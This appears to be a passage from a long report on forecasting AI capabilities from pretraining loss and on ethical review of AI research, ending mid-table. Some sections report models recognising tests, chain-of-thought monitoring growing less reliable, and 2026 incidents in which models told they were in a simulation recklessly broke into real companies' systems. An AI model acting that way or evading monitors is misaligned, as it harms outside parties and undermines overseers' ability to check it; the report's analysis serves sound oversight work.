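A developer cannot tell from a forecast of the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) began to succeed. The paper calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the small models' scores.

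Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Score on the whole task |
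|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden leap in the right column. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss rather than their size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well if they had the same design and data source. But on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

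Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a sudden change in the score can matter. An attacker who has to complete ten steps to break into a network gains nothing by completing nine, so a smooth improvement in each step can still produce an abrupt change in what attackers achieve. Evaluators can anticipate this change by recording how often small models complete each step and calculating when a larger model is likely to complete all ten, but only for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

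### OpenAI's loss curve and the proposal for common limits

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, because competitors could use them to judge how well the companies' research is going. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major new mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that can do research therefore differ by ten percentage points on this measure.

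Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that most other training methods use what a model has already learned by predicting. If so, loss could serve as a common measure of progress, even when AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. Models reach the maximum score on most tests within a few years, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training begin.

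Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. As one would expect from Popper's argument, Pachocki can predict that something important is coming but not what it is. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote more bluntly that nobody on earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

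Pachocki therefore wants companies to set common limits before anyone knows what lies beyond them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which companies would have to reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models before crossing the first limit. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects such checks to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will get better at recognising tests, so he gives a successor to this kind of monitoring as an example of a milestone.

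### Why the curve bent in 2026

The published losses also give an example of a trend that would have misled anyone who extended it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, it would have fallen by

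0.75 × 0.022 ≈ 0.017

in the nine months from February to November 2026. At the new rate, it fell by about 0.117, which would previously have taken more than five years.

This was a failure of a trend over time, and isn't evidence against scaling laws. A scaling law predicts the loss of a particular model from the computation and methods its developer plans to use. A trend over time also depends on which models the company decides to build. OpenAI's staff could have expected much of the drop, unlike outsiders, because they knew their plans and had results from small runs.

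The reason for the change is still disputed. METR published its analysis two days after OpenAI's figures. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objected that public information already explained most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated improvements almost at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came partly from how OpenAI measured it. The sample of code was small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

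Capability has not improved in step with loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a *Shortform* page begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Its models' loss barely changed in that period, and GPT-5.2's was close to GPT-4's. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but progress on the index did not speed up to match.

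A forecaster who knew the losses of OpenAI's models in advance and used them to predict the company's progress would have missed the first acceleration and overestimated the second. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

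### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models and explaining why he objected to a limit based on loss alone. The figures below are from the fullest published account, a Chinese news report by 机器之心 titled *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

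| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models predict text equally well, but each is more capable than the last. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, and most of the gains came from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. A limit on text prediction set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

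The losses in the table are comparable only within a company, because each company tests on its own code and Anthropic divides text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the line into 12 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.6. Researchers can correct for the difference in tokens by measuring loss per character, but companies would also have to agree to test on a text that none of them had trained on.

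Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. They can make the loss look worse by changing how pretraining ends, or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weaker on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its scores, and auditors could catch the lie. Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage it.

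The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and if one rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training amplifies the mistake. As evidence, he compares four recent models' scores in an automated audit of misbehaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better.

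This evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. It comes from four models made by one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing when it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would improve the monitoring models too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

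A limit on finished models also leaves companies free to continue research on training methods, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company could use a pause to find more efficient methods, then make a large jump in capability when the limit rose. For this reason, some critics of the proposal would rather limit the computation that companies use for research.

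Kaplan's case against using loss alone is convincing, mainly because of the Sonnet models and o3. But Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so their positions are fairly close. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the trained model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### When the tests run out

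The measurements Kaplan would add also have problems. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low.

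She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would need. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score shows that it is at least that good but not how much better it might be. Forecasters then struggle both to predict the next result and to check afterwards whether they were right.

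This is a particular problem for safety decisions. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it cannot do certain dangerous things. A test supports that claim only if the model fails it. The essay suggests using problems that nobody has solved, since models would take longer to reach the maximum score on them. However, a model's failure to settle a famous conjecture would be little evidence about whether it can help make a weapon.

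METR has added longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks still reveal the models' limits, but experts have to grade the answers by hand, so running many tests is slow and expensive.

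### When tests reached real systems

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would omit much of what determines whether it does harm. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no evidence that the models tried to hide what they did.

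Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). OpenAI reported a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, also during a test of hacking skill (report linked in dprkay, *dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

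The companies had foreseen the hacking skill, since they were running the tests to measure it. They could also have foreseen that a test might escape its boundaries. Because of this risk, other researchers had studied AI-controlled computer worms only on a sealed network. But the companies could not have used forecasts of loss or hacking scores to learn whether a particular test had an open connection, or how a model would behave when it was told it was in a simulation but had evidence that it wasn't.

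A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose a company runs 20,000 tests and one in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake, which makes 20 faulty tests. If the model is able to break into an outside system in 1% of them, and does so half the time when it is able, the company can expect

20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1

incidents. If a later model is able to do it in 80% of them, the expected number is 8. The figures are invented, but they show how a configuration mistake that did no harm for years can become dangerous when the model improves. A forecast of greater hacking skill was therefore a good reason to inspect the test networks again, even if nobody could predict which one would fail.

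Once one company's incident became public, others had a clear warning. But companies may not have disclosed their incidents in the order they happened, so the order of disclosure doesn't show that anyone ignored that warning.

### What a lab can know at each stage

Once a lab has settled on its methods and data, it can closely predict the loss of a large training run before starting it. It can predict average performance on familiar kinds of task less exactly, and it can use small models to estimate which skills are close to becoming reliable. It can also try out reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but the result may not carry over to the larger one. The lab cannot know which unfamiliar abilities a lower loss will bring. Some of the risk doesn't need forecasting, because the lab can decide how to isolate its tests and who may use the model.

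The lab cannot measure what the model does until after training. It can then find out how much reinforcement learning has added, whether the model tries to cheat on tasks, and how easily it recognises a test. The results will be less reliable if the model recognises tests or gets the maximum score on most of them. Evaluators therefore need time with the finished model before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested waiting some days before using a new internal model to do AI research, which would give evaluators some of that time.

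Developers learn only after release how a model performs with tools they have never seen, how well its safeguards hold up against large numbers of determined users, and whether people can repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. The summer's incidents show that a model can affect outsiders even before release if its test environment isn't properly sealed. Labs should therefore design their test environments for the most capable model their forecasts allow, rather than the most likely one. With an estimate as uncertain as Cotra's, that means preparing for a model that can do 66 hours of expert work, even if the best guess is 12 hours.

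## Trials of ethical review before AI research is done or published

Universities, AI conferences and one AI company have tried to make researchers consider the consequences of their work, at stages from the grant application to the finished paper. Forecasting harm helps prevent it only if somebody acts on the forecast, and several of these attempts were documented well enough to show what the researchers did next.

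### The gap in ordinary ethics review

American universities already have institutional review boards, which approve or reject research on people before it starts. A board must decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the likely benefits. But under the federal rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. If volunteers pose for photographs to train a face recognition system, the board considers whether the photographs are stored safely, but not whether a police state could use the finished system.

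The restriction dates from 1981, when the Department of Health and Human Services rewrote its rules after receiving more than 500 public comments (HHS, 1981). The department wanted boards to spend their time on risky experiments, so it exempted most surveys and interviews. It also dropped a plan to require review of research it did not fund. Some commentators had called the plan an intrusion on academic freedom and a form of prior restraint, or government censorship in advance.

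A board that could weigh effects on public policy could also block a study because its members disliked the likely conclusion, a worry that persists. A commenter on the PRIM&R blog wanted boards to consider downstream harm, but recalled a meeting that suggested some board staff would count research as harmful if it supported gun control.

As a result, boards miss most AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford University's decline to review projects that study an algorithm rather than human behaviour, because they don't treat them as research on human subjects. If an AI project involves volunteers, the board reviews only the risks of the study itself, whereas reviewers of dangerous pathogen research have to consider misuse.

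Lifting the US ban on ethics boards considering the downstream consequences of research might not help much on its own. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) write that only the United States has such a ban, yet they oppose having American boards take on this task. They describe the boards as overworked, poorly trained and ill-equipped to anticipate such consequences, and say there is still no strong evidence that complying with the boards protects even research participants. Consent, the usual safeguard, doesn't prevent this kind of harm either, because someone who refuses to join a study that could harm their ethnic group remains at risk if other members agree to take part.

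*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends a smaller change, in which review boards would also try to reduce risks to living people who are not research subjects but whom a study endangers. That would cover a bystander whom a test robot might hit, but probably not the victims of a criminal who later copies the robot's software.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

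Because the boards left this gap, some AI researchers asked conferences to fill it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could also send a paper to ethics specialists. The programme chairs reported that 13 papers went to the specialists that year, of which the conference rejected four and conditionally accepted seven.

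*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers about applications. In a separate survey, most authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half said they had spent less than one.

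The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Researchers could therefore write a serious assessment if given the time, but few had a reason to, because the conference set no standard of quality and stated in its guidance that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

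Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors favoured positive effects over negative ones. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". This is a crude measure, since an author who promises better cancer treatment may use none of these words. Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym of "negative", so most authors at least mentioned negative effects.

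*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports a manual analysis of 300 statements, some of which gave harms little or no attention. Some authors described only benefits, and a few declared that their work had no negative effects. Others listed benefits and then conceded in a single sentence that the military might use any method of this type. About 24% discussed bias or fairness and 19% privacy, but only 6% discussed jobs and 6% effects on news and other media. Efficiency was the most common subject, at 30%, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying who would benefit.

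Some authors argued that their method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on existing ones. That may be true of each paper, but hundreds of small improvements can add up to a large one, and a statement about a single paper has no place to address their combined effect.

NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. One item asked whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. An author could now deal with the subject anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, so it competed with the technical results for space. (The organisers allowed one extra page.)

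NeurIPS still uses this approach in 2026. Its checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and the conference rejects papers without review if they omit it. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* also contains a code of ethics that covers the broader effects of research on society and the environment. Finding out whether authors thought about their answers takes organisers far more work than checking that the checklist is there.

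### What authors change after an ethics warning

ICLR, another leading AI conference, publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so outsiders can follow what happens to a paper after a reviewer raises an ethical concern. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethics review. Of the 1,857 that were rejected or withdrawn, the team found later versions of 446 and compared each with the original.

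| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

The methods and procedures that the reviewer had questioned stayed the same in 83% of the papers. Changes in the other 17% included removing people's identities from the data, adding safety tests and restricting who could obtain the results.

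Reviewers' influence did not last long. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so there was a good chance that nobody at the next conference would mention it. One author said in an interview that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", but only three of the 25 authors agreed to be interviewed, so their opinions may be unusual.

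The 17% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of the warnings' effect. The team couldn't count researchers who abandoned a project because of a warning. If 5% of the 1,411 papers without a known later version had been abandoned for that reason, that would be 71 projects, almost as many as the 76 papers that changed. The study also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to secure acceptance. But some of the 76 may have changed for other reasons, since researchers often improve their data and tests between submissions. Comparing flagged papers with unflagged ones would have helped to separate these explanations.

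Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier ethics warnings. They also suggest that conferences review a short proposal before the main experiments begin. By the time a paper is finished, the authors have usually collected the data and built the system, so changing the method may take months, even though they can reword a paragraph quickly. Some treaty proposals go further and would have researchers register their plans.

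### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University moved the review to the start of the project in 2020. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute cannot receive the money until they complete the review. They write a statement of a page or more describing the risks to society and the design choices they will make to reduce them. The organisers began asking for the design choices because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

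At least two academics from a panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. The panel has included philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists. The readers rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments. If they are worried, they ask the researchers to respond, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, advises the institute not to fund the project.

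In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for a response, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Three cases that Bernstein and colleagues describe show how much the resulting commitments varied:

- A team building AI tutors agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with a wide range of pupils. The panel had worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and that the software would concentrate on pupils who were unlikely to drop out anyway.
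- A team developing a sensor that detects stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. The panel had asked how the team would stop employers from using the sensor to spy on staff.
- A team analysing satellite images had itself pointed out that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. The panel suggested further precautions but did not require an answer.

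The first team agreed to limit what it would build, while the second agreed mostly to add text, such as a paragraph about privacy, which an employer who wants to spy on staff can ignore.

All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. But when interviewers asked 16 researchers for details, only four, one of whom had reorganised a whole project around privacy, could name a concrete change. Six more expected the review to affect later decisions, and five saw no effect. One said the panel's advice had come too late, because the data were already collected.

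Four out of 16 is 25%, which is much closer than the survey's 58% to the 17% of ICLR papers that changed. The 25% and 17% measure different things in different groups, and 16 people is a small sample, so Stanford's review may still work better than a conference's. But the gap between 58% and 25% is a good reason to ask people what they changed rather than whether a review influenced them. Bernstein and colleagues add that some researchers applied for the grants because of the review, so the participants may have cared more about ethics than most researchers do.

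By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Bias had come up in discussions of 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures don't show how serious the risks were or how many designs changed.

One later project resembled the drug-discovery model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals adapted to design poisons. The researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. Before they had built anything, they read the examples in the instructions for the one-page statement and realised that somebody could use their tool to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists,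 found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Some researchers wanted the panel to do more. One medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Weighing the two is the hardest part of judging research in advance, and a panel that mainly suggests precautions can avoid doing it.

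### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Researchers who have already built something risky can still decide how to publish it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and studied how people used each version before releasing the next.

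By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but the delay had not prevented others from getting the technology. In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of the full-size model and estimated that anyone could copy it for about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce GPT-2 but chose not to publish his model after talking to OpenAI. His decision did little to limit access once the Brown researchers had published theirs.

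Even before the full release of GPT-2, a Harvard student, Max Weiss, showed that one of the fears about it was realistic. In October 2019 he used the model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. Volunteers who tried to tell his fakes from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss later told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

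Critics of the nine-month delay thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract publicity and had kept a useful model from academics who could have checked its claims. Supporters thought the delay was a small sacrifice and that AI companies needed to practice careful release before their models became really dangerous.

The critics were probably right about GPT-2. Nobody reported a wave of fake news soon after OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. But OpenAI correctly foresaw how people would misuse later models, though it overestimated how soon they would do so and how much they would achieve. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and articles. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

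The dispute also encouraged the Partnership on AI to develop its advice on publication. In 2021 it suggested ways to delay or limit publication, and recommended that research managers consider a project's consequences early and praise researchers who identify harms in their own work. It also advised conferences to review a paper's risks separately from its technical quality. Without such measures, an author who describes a danger honestly may give reviewers a reason to reject the paper.

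### Researchers who build hacking agents

If naming a danger led researchers to reduce it, the effect should be easiest to see in research where the danger is obvious. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that presented AI agents for testing computer security by breaking into systems.

Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that people could misuse the work. Only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend specifically against AI attackers. Four (7%) explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision to go ahead.

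The researchers took more care over safety in their own laboratories. About 91% of the papers described precautions such as sealed test systems or human approval of the agent's actions. These precautions protect the experiment from accidents, but they have no effect once somebody else has a copy of the agent. Public code accompanied 39% of the papers. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the company that made the model.

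Papers that acknowledged misuse offered more help to defenders. Of these papers, 52% gave some countermeasure, including general advice such as keeping systems up to date, compared with 9% of the rest. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance with so few papers. Acknowledging misuse may also not have caused the difference, since authors who care about misuse are more likely both to acknowledge it and to suggest countermeasures.

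Happe and Cito could judge only what the papers reported. Another 43% of the papers didn't say whether the code was available, and some of those authors may have kept it private for safety without saying so. Even if all of them had done so, and general advice also counted as a countermeasure, 30% of the papers would still have had none.

Six leading security conferences had ethics rules for 2026 that allowed them to reject non-compliant papers. The strictest, USENIX Security, asks authors to weigh harms against benefits, justify going ahead, and list any risks they have not reduced. Most of the 54 papers came before these rules, so repeating the study in a few years could show whether the rules make a difference. Happe and Cito are sceptical because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by writing about harm without preventing any.

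### Ritual or cheap improvement

The evidence partly supports critics who call ethics review a ritual. Authors wrote short statements because they had to, made concessions while their scores were at stake, and described dangers they did little about. A perfunctory paragraph on ethics can even do harm if it reassures readers that somebody has dealt with the problem. Waeiss and colleagues, who include organisers of Stanford's review, recognise that their process could become a perfunctory checklist as it grows, because reading hundreds of proposals carefully takes a lot of academics' time.

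Review can be worthwhile even if it changes few projects. Suppose the researchers and the panel together spend 20 hours on each proposal, and one project in four changes in some concrete way. That is 80 hours of work for each changed project, which costs $8,000 at $100 an hour. (The hours and the wage are guesses.) The Stanford grants averaged about $400,000, so a change that makes one of the funded projects noticeably safer could easily be worth $8,000. By the same calculation, the case is weaker for a conference that asks thousands of authors for a statement after they have finished the work.

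None of these trials measured whether review prevented harm, so nobody knows how much the changes improved safety. The trials measured what researchers wrote, what they said had influenced them, and in some cases what they changed. Measuring harm directly would take a very large trial. If 1% of projects caused serious harm and review halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 projects with review and 4,700 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas Stanford reviewed about 160 projects in its first few years.

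A smaller trial could at least show whether review improves research plans. A funder could choose at random which projects go through review, then ask independent experts to judge the final designs without telling them which had been reviewed. Stanford didn't run its review this way, and doing so would mean releasing some grants without review. But most funders don't review societal risks, so one could run the trial by adding review for half of its projects.

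Stanford's method works only on researchers who need the university's money, and AI companies don't. They can also avoid conference review by releasing a model without submitting a paper. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving their researchers other resources they need, such as new staff. Computing power is the obvious choice for frontier AI research, since nobody can start a large training run without it. Each company would still choose its own reviewers and could overrule them.

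## Arguments about who should decide

Ethical review can prevent harm only if somebody has the authority to stop a project when reviewers are worried. That authority could belong to the individual researcher, scientists as a community, the company or funder, the state, the people affected, or an international body. These candidates can be compared by whether they know enough to judge the project, whether their incentives favour an honest judgement, whether the people at risk have reason to accept their authority, and whether they can enforce a decision when others want to go ahead anyway.

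### The individual researcher

The researcher usually knows most about the project. Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists can be negligent like anyone else, gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some of its builders worried would start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. The physicist Hans Bethe investigated and concluded that this was impossible. Hardly anyone outside the project could have raised or answered the question. Douglas adds that some risky choices concern details of method that never appear in the published paper.

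She warns scientists that they lose autonomy if they hand responsibility for consequences to others. Ethics boards for research on people already take over part of this responsibility, and scientists give up a little freedom in exchange. Scientists who want to keep the rest of their freedom have to think about consequences themselves.

Scientists have good reason to accept responsibility for their research, but that does not show that everyone else should leave the decision to them. Bethe and his colleagues were judging a risk to all of humanity, and nobody else had a say. Researchers also have careers to protect, and some own shares in the company they work for. Those who refuse to take part cannot stop others from continuing. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat, and the others finished the bomb without him. Researchers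 have the right to refuse to take part, but that does not give them a right to expose other people to danger.

### Scientists as a community

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought scientists should govern themselves collectively. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish as fast as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs them all, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They work fastest in sight of one another, because whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the next one. Scientists do the same when they choose problems based on one another's published results.

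Scientists can judge one another's work, although nobody understands more than a tiny part of science. Each scientist can assess work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements connect subjects as distant as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi concluded that a central planner would bring progress almost to a standstill.

Polanyi's evidence against planning science included an exercise that began in 1945, when a British funding body asked the Royal Society which subjects universities were neglecting. Polanyi sat on one of the Society's committees and found the lists they produced vague and trivial. The universities seem to have ignored them. One weak exercise is little evidence against all planning. It also concerned which subjects to encourage, and someone who wants to stop a dangerous project doesn't have to know which research is most promising. Polanyi himself wrote, "You can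 kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," which implies that restraint is possible.

Polanyi also recalls a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell could not think of any technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb provided one a few months later. Polanyi rightly says that Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began. But by January 1945, thousands of people were building the bomb, and its leading physicists knew what it would do. Polanyi and Russell did not know about it because the project was secret.

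The main weakness of his argument is that he mostly considers losses within science. He admits that scientists sometimes reject original work by mistake, and accepts this as necessary to keep out cranks. But if they misjudge a dangerous virus or AI model, people outside science suffer. Scientists who adjust to one another's results have no automatic way of noticing such harm, just as a factory's prices don't reflect the damage its smoke does to the neighbours.

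Polanyi also excludes industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and these are where almost all frontier AI research now takes place. His method requires researchers to see one another's results, but AI companies keep many of their results secret. The scientific community can still enforce restraint through journals, as it did with fission in 1940, but a company that doesn't need to publish can ignore the journals' restrictions.

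### When any one lab can go ahead

Even well-meaning experts make bad decisions as a group if each is free to act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was shutting the public out of the debate.

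Suppose *N* labs could each carry out the same harmful project, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. One lab judges correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the labs judge independently, all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each lab independently has a 5% chance of overrating a project enough to proceed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% for five labs and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% for 20. This can happen even if no lab is greedy or careless, because the lab that most overrates the project decides for everyone.

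Under majority rule, a harmful project would proceed only if at least three of the five labs were wrong, which has a chance of about 0.1%. Giving every lab a veto makes a harmful project even less likely to proceed, but it also means a good project is blocked if any one lab wrongly judges it harmful, and each lab might have a 5% chance of making that mistake too.

| Rule for five labs | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project blocked |
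|---|---|---|
| Any one lab may go ahead | 23% | almost 0% |
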